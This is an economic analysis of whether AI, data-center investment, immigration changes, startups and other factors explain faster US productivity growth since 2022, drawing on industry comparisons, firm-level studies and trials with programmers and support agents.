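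The official data may miss some of the American contribution. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may wrongly count some AI servers as supplies that firms use up instead of investment. They may also miss some of the income that US chip designers earn from hardware made abroad. Chip design brings in a lot of money per hour worked, so including the missing income would raise measured productivity.

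In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) measured how much AI investment contributed to growth by combining software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusting for trade. The contribution was meaningful from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026. However, it varied because imports offset much of the investment in quarters when imports jumped, so a single quarter is a poor guide to the effect of the boom.

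The boom can also raise productivity indirectly. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, points out that high share prices for AI companies have made households wealthier and helped sustain consumer spending (Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*). When sales are strong, businesses get more output from their existing staff and machines. That would fit the rise in utilization in the San Francisco Fed's data, but the productivity gain would disappear if share prices and spending fell.

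### Selling AI is different from using it

Once a data center is running, its owner can produce a great deal with very little labor. Carpinelli and colleagues found that cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent out a rack that costs $4.5 million to deploy and about $0.2 million to run. They expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP over the following quarters as the investment had.

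Whether sales of AI services add directly to US GDP depends on who buys them. If a household pays for a chatbot subscription, or a foreign company rents computing power in Virginia, the payment adds to GDP directly. If an American accounting firm pays $1 million for AI services, the seller's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million, but the accounting firm's falls by the same amount because its costs have gone up. National output rises only if the service helps the firm produce more or frees up workers for something else. If it does neither, the AI industry looks more productive and its customers look less productive, but national productivity does not rise.

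No available data show how AI sales are split between these groups. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share goes to final users, because few other businesses had adopted AI in depth when they wrote. They also measured technology's contribution by adding up the output of technology industries, which includes sales of services as well as investment. By this measure, technology contributed 0.5 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40% of GDP growth in that half-year. These figures cover all of computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design, so AI's contribution must be smaller.

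Brynjolfsson's claim is about businesses that produce more because they use AI. The Decoder was right that he should have separated this effect from spending on data centers. It also suggested that such spending might explain much of the growth he cited, but the net figures don't support that.

### Changes in who is working

Average productivity can rise when less productive workers leave, even if no one who stays becomes more productive. The Economist suggests this happened in 2025, when tighter immigration policy removed many workers from low-productivity industries such as farming and construction, and temporary employment fell sharply. It doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

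A simple approximation shows what the sizes would have to be:

rise in average productivity ≈ share of hours lost × (1 − relative productivity of those hours).

If the missing workers would have produced half as much per hour as the average worker, losing 1% of hours raises average productivity by about 0.5%. Productivity growth over the four quarters of 2025 was 0.9 points above its average in the previous business cycle. To explain that whole difference, the economy would have had to lose about 1.8% of its hours in one year, equivalent to nearly 3 million jobs. That would imply that hours would have grown by about 2% without the loss, well above their average growth of 0.4% a year since 2019. A loss of 0.5% of hours is more plausible, and would have added about a quarter of a point to productivity growth.

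The official figures suggest that the effect was small, since changes in workers' age, education and sex added only 0.1 percentage points more than usual to productivity growth in 2025. Those categories would miss some of the change, because two people of the same age and education can have very different jobs. On the other hand, farmworkers can't have affected the headline productivity figure, since it covers only the nonfarm business sector.

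Immigration also doesn't explain why productivity growth began to accelerate. The Federal Reserve reports that immigration was strong from 2022 to June 2024 and then slowed sharply. If new immigrants tend to start in less productive jobs, their arrival should have held down productivity growth in 2023 and 2024, when the acceleration began. By the same reasoning, the slowdown in immigration should have raised productivity growth in 2025.

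Slower immigration is only one reason for weak job growth. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, attributed the slowdown partly to lower immigration and fewer people seeking work, but also to softer demand for labor from employers (Jefferson, 2026, *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*). Both AI and an ordinary loss of business confidence could have contributed to that softer demand.

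Official hours may also have left out a growing number of unauthorized immigrants, as Fleming suspects. If so, the figures exaggerated productivity growth during the immigration surge. If those uncounted workers later left the country, output would fall while recorded hours stayed the same, so measured growth in 2025 and 2026 would be too low. But if unauthorized immigrants in recorded jobs stayed and moved to unrecorded ones to avoid immigration enforcement, measured growth would be too high. Without better counts of these workers, the direction of the error in those two years is unclear.

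### New firms, job changes and labor shortages

The pandemic set off a surge in new businesses that economists had not expected. Federal Reserve Board economist Ryan Decker documents it in a set of slides, *What does the pandemic surge in (U.S.) startups mean?* (2025). Applications from businesses likely to hire staff rose by 35%. From the spring of 2021 to the autumn of 2024, newly opened workplaces created about 1 million jobs a quarter, up from 850,000 in 2019. The surge was strong in high-tech industries, including software publishing, data processing and scientific research.

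New firms can raise productivity because they are more likely to adopt new technology and don't have old ways of working to undo. The Federal Reserve called them a key contributor to the faster productivity growth since 2019, but said much about them was still unknown. The timing fits this explanation, since the surge in new firms began before productivity growth sped up, and young firms need a few years to grow.

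However, the number of extra jobs looks too small for a large direct effect on productivity. An extra 150,000 jobs a quarter for 14 quarters comes to 2.1 million, or about 1.3% of US payroll jobs, even if every new workplace survived. If those jobs were 20% more productive than the ones they replaced, national productivity would be about 0.3% higher, a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year. New firms could still have a larger effect if a few grew very large or forced older competitors to improve. In *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*, Decker and Haltiwanger (2023) found "early hints of a revival of business dynamism" but thought it was too early to know whether it would last.

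The surge in business applications has partly lasted. *America's Productivity Pop Has a Startup Backstory* (Pethokoukis 2026) cites a Richmond Fed note showing that applications were still well above their pre-2020 level. But Decker had seen signs of cooling by mid-2025, when applications and the number of new employers seemed to be diverging. He also thinks remote work and developments in AI probably contributed to the high-tech part of the surge, so AI could still deserve some credit even if new firms raised productivity.

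Job changes are a more convincing explanation for the early years. Workers quit at unusually high rates in 2021 and 2022, and many moved to jobs where they could produce and earn more. Decker found that counties with larger increases in quitting had larger increases in business applications, while layoffs were much more weakly linked to applications. He infers that many people quit to start or join new businesses.

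When workers move to jobs that suit them better, productivity rises and stays higher, but it keeps rising this way only while people keep moving to better jobs. By early 2025, the rates of quitting and job changing had returned to their pre-pandemic levels or below, and the Federal Reserve judged that they were unlikely to still be adding much to productivity growth. A year later, Jefferson described a labor market with little hiring and little firing.

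Labor shortages had a similar effect. Restaurants, warehouses and other businesses that could not find staff had a reason to buy labor-saving equipment or simplify their work. Jefferson counts this among the possible one-time factors. Musalem gives it more weight. He says that firms have invested in automation for several years because labor and other costs rose quickly, and that this is "likely a major source" of the faster productivity growth since the pandemic. He considers AI a plausible contributor but probably not the only one.

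Musalem's explanation would be more persuasive if investment had risen more, but capital deepening explains less than a third of the increase in productivity growth since 2019. Some automation may have been cheap and effective enough to show up mostly as higher total factor productivity, but we couldn't confirm that from investment data. Musalem doubts that gains of this kind will persist. Staff at his bank put the probability that the economy was in a high-growth regime in early 2026 at 25%.

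The increase to be explained has also grown. When the Federal Reserve listed these causes in February 2025, it was trying to explain business-sector productivity growth of 1.8% a year since 2019, only 0.3 percentage points above the previous cycle. A year later, Jefferson put growth at 2.2%, or 0.7 points above the previous cycle, partly because revisions had raised the figures for earlier years. Causes that seemed sufficient to explain the smaller increase may not fully explain the larger one.

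### Which explanations fit which years?

| Explanation | 2022–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers moving to better jobs | Good fit | Poor fit, since job changing has slowed |
| Automation after labor shortages | Good fit | Probably fading |
| New firms | Good timing, small direct effect | Possible, as surviving firms grow |
| Less immigration, fewer temporary jobs | Poor fit while immigration was high | Good fit, probably a small effect |
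| Building data centers | Poor fit at the start, when spending was small | Good fit, at most about half a point in 2025 |
| Using generative AI | Poor fit at the start | Possible |

The best explanation for the early years is a combination of pandemic adjustments, with AI contributing little. The later years are harder to explain, because the adjustments that best account for 2022–2024 have mostly ended. Data centers and a changed workforce could be part of the explanation. If building data centers took half as many hours per dollar of output as other work, it would have added about a quarter of a percentage point in 2025. Losing half a percent of hours from low-productivity jobs would have added another quarter of a point. Together these would make up a little over half of the 0.9 points by which growth in 2025 exceeded the old average, leaving about 0.4 points for the use of AI, new firms,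 busier workers and measurement error. These values are illustrative, but they show that Brynjolfsson could be partly right even if AI use doesn't explain the whole difference.

Better data could narrow the range. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the national accounts have no separate line for AI. If BEA recorded spending on AI data centers and sales of AI services separately, economists could recalculate productivity growth without the companies that build and sell AI. Any remaining acceleration would have to come from their customers' use of AI or from something unrelated to AI.

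Statisticians could test the workforce explanation by recalculating growth while holding each industry's share of hours constant. If the recalculated figure for 2025 were much lower than the published one, the departure of workers from low-productivity industries would be an important cause. Figures on output per hour by the age of the firm would show whether businesses founded since 2020 are raising the average. Comparing countries would be a rougher test. Decker shows that business registrations also surged in Australia and France, but not in Germany. If new firms are a major cause of faster productivity growth, growth should eventually increase somewhat in Australia and France too.

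## Did productivity grow faster in industries that use more AI?

US industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth since about 2023, but the correlation is weak and doesn't show that AI caused the difference. At least one of the heaviest users, the information sector, was already growing much faster than the rest of the economy before generative AI existed. Economists at three regional Federal Reserve banks have compared industries this way, as has Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group.

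If AI is raising productivity, growth should have risen most in the industries that use it most. Comparing industries also helps separate AI's effect from that of a boom in consumer spending, which lifts most industries at once and so can't easily explain why productivity would grow faster in insurance than in hotels. But the comparison can't measure AI's effect on the national total, because it would miss any increase in growth that was the same in every industry.

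### Adoption and exposure

AI adoption is the share of firms or workers who report using AI, while AI exposure is how much of an industry's work AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A law office that bans chatbots has high exposure but no adoption.

Adoption can be a result of growth, because a firm that has a good year may spend some of the profit on AI. Exposure avoids this problem, since a good year doesn't change how many of a lawyer's tasks AI could do. But exposure measures only potential use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in adoption between occupations. In most occupations where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers use it.

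Surveys of adoption also disagree widely. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026) reports that 7% of US firms used AI to produce goods and services in 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while 43% of US workers used it for their jobs in early 2026. In her *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, Raffaella Sadun of Harvard Business School cites a survey of executives that puts the share of US firms using AI at 78%. The Census question was narrow, and the executives came mostly from large firms. An undercount does little harm to comparisons between industries if it affects them all in proportion, because their ranking stays the same. But it matters a great deal when estimating how much each AI user gains.

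### Growth in the industries that use AI most

Çakır Melek and Miller of the Kansas City Fed combined the Chicago Fed's figures for output per hour by industry with the share of firms in each industry that told the Census Bureau they used AI. They then fitted the straight line that came closest to all the industries. For the period from the end of 2023 to mid-2025, it was approximately

annual productivity growth = 0.8% + 0.2 × the percentage of firms using AI.

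The fitted line predicts productivity growth of 1.8% a year for an industry where 5% of firms used AI, and 4.8% for one where 20% did. Its R-squared is 0.19, which means AI adoption accounted for about a fifth of the variation in growth between industries.

In *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity* (July 2026), Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed found a similar pattern using an index of exposure, which scores each industry by how well AI could perform its tasks. Productivity in the three most exposed sectors (information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services) had grown by 3.7% a year since the start of 2024, compared with 1.7% in the rest of the economy. These sectors accounted for 16% of hours worked but 40% of the national productivity gain.

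Those figures are consistent if the three sectors, which produce more per hour than average, account for about 23% of output. If their productivity had grown at 1.7%, like that of the other sectors, national productivity growth would have been about half a percentage point lower. That is a large effect, but it includes any lead these sectors would have had without AI.

Neither study subtracts that earlier lead when it fits its line, and the lead was large in the information sector. The St. Louis Fed calculates that output per worker in information grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. But it had already averaged 7.7% growth a year since 2010, compared with 1.2% for the economy. A long-standing lead of that size will produce a positive link between AI use and productivity growth even if AI has no effect. Growth in the latest year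 was well above the sector's own average, but one year in a sector that employs 1.8% of workers is weak evidence.

### Growth compared with each industry's own past

*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, November 2025) compared each industry's productivity growth with its own trend before the pandemic. It measured AI use with a survey that asked workers how much time AI saved them. Industries where workers reported saving one percentage point more of their hours had productivity growth about 2.7 percentage points higher relative to trend, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. The correlation was 0.32, or an R-squared of about 0.10.

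Time savings alone can't explain a slope of 2.7, because they should produce a slope of about one at most. If workers finish their usual work in 1% fewer hours and go home early, output stays the same, so output per hour rises by about 1%. Productivity rises by the same amount if they stay and use the saved time to produce more at their usual pace. If they spend that time on their phones instead, productivity doesn't rise.

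Workers might underestimate the time they save, since they may not count AI that runs in the background of other software. The survey question also misses improvements in quality. But to bring the slope down to one, workers would have to be reporting only about 37% of their true savings. Random mistakes in their answers can't explain a slope above one either, because they blur the differences between industries and usually flatten the fitted line.

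The more likely explanation is that the industries where AI saves the most time also differ in other ways that raise productivity. Education may be one of them. Bass and Leukhina (2025), in *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery*, found that industries with more college graduates also tended to have faster productivity growth in recent years. AI users are often graduates, so it is hard to separate the effects of education and AI with only a couple of dozen industries. Luck could also have contributed. With 20 industries, a correlation of 0.32 or stronger, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in six.

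Bick, Blandin and Deming did not claim that their result proved causation. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), they and two European co-authors used newer data and replaced time savings with the share of workers using AI in each US industry. They found a stronger correlation, of 0.46. From the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, industries with adoption 10 percentage points higher gained an extra 2.9 points of productivity relative to their old trends.

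They also measured from the end of 2019, which gave an extra 3.7 points. That is only about 0.8 points more than the other result, so industries that now use a lot of AI had pulled ahead only slightly in the three years before ChatGPT. After its release, they pulled ahead about four times as fast. This is the best sign in the US industry data that AI itself is involved, though Carollo and colleagues could still be right that something else started the national pickup. The earlier period is hard to interpret because the pandemic disrupted restaurants and hotels, which use little AI, far more than offices. That could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

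### Where the national pickup came from

An industry can grow quickly and still hardly affect the national figure. What matters for the total is

contribution = the industry's productivity growth × its share of the economy.

An industry that makes up 2% of the economy and grows by 10% adds 0.2 percentage points to national growth, less than the 0.3 points added by an industry that makes up 15% and grows by 2%.

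Çakır Melek and Miller calculated how much each industry's contribution to productivity growth had changed since the 2010s and compared the changes with AI adoption. Adoption explained less than 3% of the variation (R-squared = 0.027). Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported using less AI.

They also found that industries producing about a third of output accounted for all of the net growth in productivity between mid-2022 and mid-2025. When they added up the industries' contributions from lowest to highest, the total stayed below zero until they had included 64% of the economy. Growth in the 2010s was spread more evenly. The four biggest contributors were retail, information, real estate, and professional and technical services. These industries had also led before the pandemic, but their contributions had since nearly doubled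 on average.

The very low R-squared doesn't show that AI had no effect within industries, because an industry's contribution to national growth depends on its size as well as its own growth. Suppose two industries have the same adoption rate and AI adds two points to growth in both. If one makes up 2% of the economy and the other 12%, their contributions rise by 0.04 and 0.24 points. On a graph of contributions against adoption, the two would be far apart, even though AI had the same effect on each. The low R-squared does show that AI adoption is a poor guide to which industries drove the national pickup.

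Syverson ran a similar test over a longer period. He calculated how much each sector's contribution to productivity growth changed from its 2007–19 average to 2019–25, weighting sectors by their share of hours worked. He then compared those changes with AI adoption in the 2025 Census survey. Sectors that used more AI tended to have larger increases, but the link was weak and there were few sectors, so he could not rule out chance.

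The strength of the link between AI use and productivity acceleration depends heavily on retail, where productivity accelerated sharply even though few retailers use AI. When Syverson left retail out, the link became more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. He rightly warned that this was "thin statistical ice", because dropping observations after seeing the results can make many weak patterns look strong, and nobody has given an independent reason to exclude retail. Retail's acceleration also shows that something other than AI can produce a gain of that size in a large sector. However, Syverson's later period starts three years before ChatGPT's release, which would dilute any effect of generative AI.

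### The same industries in Europe

AI can do the same tasks in a French bank as in an American one, but people use it much more in some countries than in others. If AI is making exposed industries grow quickly, they should do so mainly in countries where people use it.

Davis tested this by repeating his US comparison for the European Union. He found no link between a sector's AI exposure and its recent productivity growth across the EU as a whole. He then fitted a separate line for each major EU country and compared the slopes with a measure of AI use. The link between exposure and productivity growth was stronger in countries that used AI more. Productivity in exposed sectors grew slowly in Germany and Spain, where AI use was low by his measure, and the US link was about as strong as expected given the country's high AI use.

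The measure, the Anthropic AI Usage Index, covers only Anthropic's Claude. It compares Claude use per working-age person with the world average, and at the end of 2025 it stood at 3.69 for the United States and 1.85 for the EU. Claude use might be a reasonable proxy for AI use if Claude's market share were similar everywhere, but the index doesn't count use of ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot.

Other data suggest that this affects the ranking. The index puts France at 2.66, well above Germany at 1.79. Bick and colleagues, using surveys that cover all AI tools, found fairly high adoption in Germany and much lower adoption in France. French workers also reported the smallest time savings among the seven countries surveyed. If Davis's comparison used the survey data, Germany would move toward the high-use end, but growth in its exposed sectors would still be weak. The comparison includes only a few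 countries, so this change could noticeably weaken the pattern.

Bick and colleagues used a stricter method for Europe. They had about 270 observations, each covering one industry in one of 29 countries, and controlled for each country's overall growth and each industry's growth across Europe. For example, they compared productivity growth at Swedish information firms with what one would expect from Sweden's overall growth and the information industry's growth across Europe. This prevents industries that grow quickly everywhere from distorting the results.

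From 2022 to 2024, productivity grew between 1.1 and 2.6 percentage points a year faster in industries where AI adoption was 10 percentage points higher, depending on whether outliers and utilities were excluded. A placebo test repeated the comparison for 2015–19. Generative AI could not have affected growth in those years, so any link would point to some other difference between the industries. The test showed only a small link, which chance could explain.

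The placebo test makes the European result more convincing than any of the US ones, but it leaves some doubt. In the version that excludes both outliers and utilities, the link between AI use and productivity growth was 1.2 points a year in 2022–24 and 0.2 points in 2015–19. The published significance levels imply a margin of error of about 1.1 points on the difference, so the link probably strengthened but may not have. The adoption figures are also from 2025, after the growth they are supposed to explain, so some firms may have bought AI because they were already doing well.

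The two European findings are compatible. Davis compared exposed sectors with less exposed ones, while Bick and colleagues compared the same sectors in different countries. If many European banks and law firms have yet to use AI much, exposure would be a poor predictor of growth, but actual use could still matter.

### Why the link doesn't prove that AI is the cause

All four US results show a positive link between AI and productivity growth. They are not independent, though, because they cover largely the same industries and overlapping years, and two use the same Census survey of AI adoption. If the official figures overstated productivity in software or finance, for example, all four could be wrong in the same direction.

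Good management could explain part of the link, because well-run firms tend to adopt new technology and to be more productive anyway. Bick and colleagues cite a 2023 British survey in which 20% of firms in the top tenth for management quality used AI, compared with 2% in the bottom tenth. If good managers are more common in some industries, those industries could have both more AI and faster productivity growth without AI causing it. Controlling for an industry's past growth helps only if the advantage of good management hasn't changed. It may have grown during the pandemic, when firms had to reorganize quickly.

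Another problem is that some of the gains may come from selling AI rather than using it. Within the information sector, Çakır Melek and Miller found that the gains had shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications toward publishing, which includes software, and data processing and hosting. In professional services, the gains were concentrated in computer systems design and miscellaneous services. Many companies in these industries sell AI or the computing power and advice that go with it.

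Uncounted investment could instead make the measured link between AI use and productivity growth weaker than the true one, if firms in high-adoption industries are still in the early dip of the J-curve. Sadun expects this dip to be steeper for generative AI than for earlier technologies, because firms have to experiment to find out what it is good for.

Davis warned that his results showed correlation, "not causation". His data support that warning, but not his conclusion that high AI use in the United States was leading to fast growth in the exposed sectors.

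### What happens when researchers compare firms

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using data on individual firms to compare AI users with non-users in the same industry. They still have to account for firms choosing whether to adopt AI.

*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites a study by Calvino and Fontanelli, whose data suggest that French firms using AI were more productive mainly because productive firms were more likely to adopt it. Firms that developed their own AI were the exception.

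*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies that used more AI did not always have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. The gains may not have arrived yet. Outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may also find AI more attractive, which would hide any benefit. Revenue per employee is also a crude measure, since a company can raise it by outsourcing work.

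In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues made the most serious attempt to isolate cause and effect, using data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. According to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, they matched each European firm with American firms of similar size, sector and investment intensity, then predicted its AI use from how many of those American firms had adopted AI. A European firm's success doesn't affect how many similar American firms use AI, so this removes the problem of successful firms buying AI with their profits. They estimated that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4%, with the largest gains in medium and large firms and no loss of jobs in the short term.

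The method is valid only if American AI adoption is related to European productivity through AI alone, which may not be true. If large firms that invest heavily benefited in both the US and Europe from something else, such as cloud computing, the method would count that gain as an effect of AI too.

Still, 4% is a useful benchmark for the industry results. Suppose AI benefits only the firms or workers who use it, and that users are of average size. If productivity grows two percentage points more in industries where adoption is 10 points higher, each user's productivity must have risen by about 20%. The table shows the gain per user implied by each of the main estimates.

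| Comparison | Extra productivity with 10 points more adoption | Implied gain per user |
|---|---|---|
| US industries, end of 2023 to mid-2025 (Çakır Melek and Miller) | 2.0 points a year | 20% a year per firm |
| US industries, end of 2022 to late 2025 (Bick and colleagues) | 2.9 points in total | 29% per worker |
| European industries, 2022–24 (Bick and colleagues) | 2.2 to 5.2 points in total | 22% to 52% per firm |
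| Individual European firms (Aldasoro and colleagues) | 0.4 points in total | 4% per firm |

The implied gains in the first three rows are too large to come only from AI's effect on its users. The second row would also mean that AI use by 43% of American workers had raised national productivity by about 12% in less than three years, when growth from all causes was about 7%.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the adoption figures. European firms are five times as likely to use AI for any business purpose as to use it in producing goods and services. If the Census survey, whose question is similarly narrow, missed the same proportion of American users, the implied gain in the first row would fall from 20% to 4% a year. Large firms also adopt AI more often than small ones (45% compared with 24% in the study by Aldasoro and colleagues), so AI users' share of an industry's output is larger than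 their share of its firms. And AI has improved since those researchers collected their data, so the gain per user may now be higher than 4%.

The correction for undercounting doesn't help with the second row, which uses a broad survey of workers. Those workers reported that AI saved users about 6% of their hours, only a fifth of the 29% that the industry comparison implies. If their reports are roughly right, AI explains perhaps a fifth of the gap in growth between American industries that use it heavily and those that don't, and other differences between the industries explain most of the rest.

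## What do workers, firms and trials report?

Trials mostly find that AI speeds up particular tasks, often by 15% or more, yet most executives say it hasn't changed their company's productivity. Both can be true, because a faster task raises a company's output per hour only if staff use the saved time well and the rest of the work keeps pace. Studies of programmers, which follow the work from lines of code to finished software, find that most of the gain is lost between the two.

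### Gains on single tasks

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) was one of the first large workplace studies of generative AI. It covered 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. An AI assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The company gave the assistant to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour.

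Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. Agents kept some of the gain when software outages made the assistant unavailable, which suggests they had learned from it.

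Even this clear result is weak evidence about productivity across the whole company. Customers don't bring more problems just because agents can solve 15% more per hour, so the company gains mainly by needing fewer hours of support. If support made up 10% of all hours worked at the company, it could handle the same number of problems with about 1.3% fewer total hours.

Early trials with programmers found similar gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, each of which gave a random selection of developers a tool that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers again gained more.

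Experienced developers have had more mixed results. In early 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again choosing at random which tasks they could use AI on. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the original trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. An 18% cut in time means about 22% more tasks per hour. Both estimates are very uncertain, and neither rules out a slowdown of up to 9%.

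METR considers these results unreliable, mostly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helps most with those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the true gain is probably larger than the estimate. The refusals show that developers value AI, but people can prefer a tool that makes work more pleasant even if they don't produce much more with it.

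In November 2026, METR ran a different kind of trial, in which all participants used AI and were randomly assigned a model. They had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The newer model alone made people about 1.8 times as fast, so trials from 2025 probably understate what AI can now do on such tasks. However, the pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and had no group working without AI.

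### From code to finished software

Programmers leave detailed records of their work, so researchers can see how far a gain at one stage carries through to later ones. A developer saves small changes, called commits, and bundles them into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it goes into the shared code. After many pull requests, the team publishes a new version, called a release, and users get nothing from the work until then.

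*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

AI's share of this increase is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and compared it with the output of co-workers whose AI use hadn't changed. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the old level. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once in early 2026 and may or may not have come from AI. Two stricter statistical methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14%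 and 18%, and neither was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Developers don't seem to have met the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, where the gain was 44%. The gain in older code was 12% and statistically uncertain. He and his colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

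The extra code doubled each reviewer's load, because total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company coped mainly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but slower-growing problems might not show up for years.

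Developers can double their pull requests without doubling the useful software they produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through each stage of production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: those that complete code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

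| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links. If people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to publish, faster coding soon stops helping. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, where zero would mean that more of one can't replace any of the other.

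A simplified version with one stage shows how strong the effect is. If code and human work matter equally and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × human work<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If a company produces 2.8 times as much code with no change in human work, its output rises by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. If the company also does 50% more reviewing and testing, output rises by 80%. By this reasoning, companies that have already sped up their coding would gain much more from improving review and testing than from generating more code.

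The count of releases could understate the gain, because one release may contain more improvements than another. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps during their first three months hadn't increased, and a growing share had almost no users. However, these marketplaces don't cover the software that companies write for their own use, where many of the gains for the wider economy would have to appear.

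*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) comes closest to measuring what companies get from AI coding tools. It uses records from 718 firms, including the tasks and projects each one finished, to compare firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. AI agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished tasks and projects rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the code needed revision. The firms' total employment also hardly changed, so their output per worker can't have risen much.

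But Chen and Stratton can only rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. In the GitHub data, pull requests rose 150% and releases rose 30%, a fifth as much. If the same ratio held in these firms, 23% more pull requests would mean about 5% more finished software, an increase too small for their data to rule out. That would be a good result for most industries, though far smaller than the increase in coding.

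At the same ratio, the 1.5-fold gain at He and colleagues' company would mean roughly 9% more finished software. The company was then spending $856 per developer per month on its main AI tool, or about $10,000 a year. If a developer costs $200,000 a year and produces about that much in value, the tool would cost 5% of that value, which is more than half of the gain. Output per hour would rise by 9%, but total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by much less.

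### The time workers say they save

Few jobs leave records as good as a programmer's, so economists have to survey other workers. In a national survey in November 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked people who had used generative AI for work in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The answers averaged 5.4% of working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). The researchers then used these answers to make an estimate for the whole economy.

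- **From users to all workers.** About 22% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, and 22% of 5.4% is 1.2%. The published figure is 1.4% of all hours, probably because users work longer hours than other people.
- **From hours to output.** A standard model of production, combined with data on wages, turns the 1.4% into a productivity gain of 1.1%. The gain is smaller than the time saved because output also depends on equipment. If labor's weight is 61%, as in the official growth accounts, 1.4% more labor raises output by about 0.9%. Giving more weight to the hours of better-paid workers, who probably use AI more, could account for the rest.
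- **A check against trials.** AI assisted somewhere between 1.3% and 5.4% of all working hours. Dividing 1.1% by the midpoint implies that workers were about 33% more productive in the hours when they used AI, which Bick and his co-authors consider in line with the average of several experiments.

The 1.1% is the total gain up to late 2024, not a yearly rate. It is correct only if workers know how long a task would have taken without AI and spend the saved time producing something else of similar value. If they produce nothing in half of that time, the gain falls to about 0.55%. Bick and his co-authors warn that workers may take the time as leisure if they can finish their tasks faster without their employers knowing.

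The estimate also leaves out the extra time AI takes from other people. A developer may truthfully report saving three hours by generating code, while a colleague spends an extra hour checking it. People who don't use AI aren't asked about the time they spend reading reports that are longer because a coworker used it. Adding up individual savings therefore overstates the total, and the doubled load on reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study suggests that the overstatement could be considerable in software.

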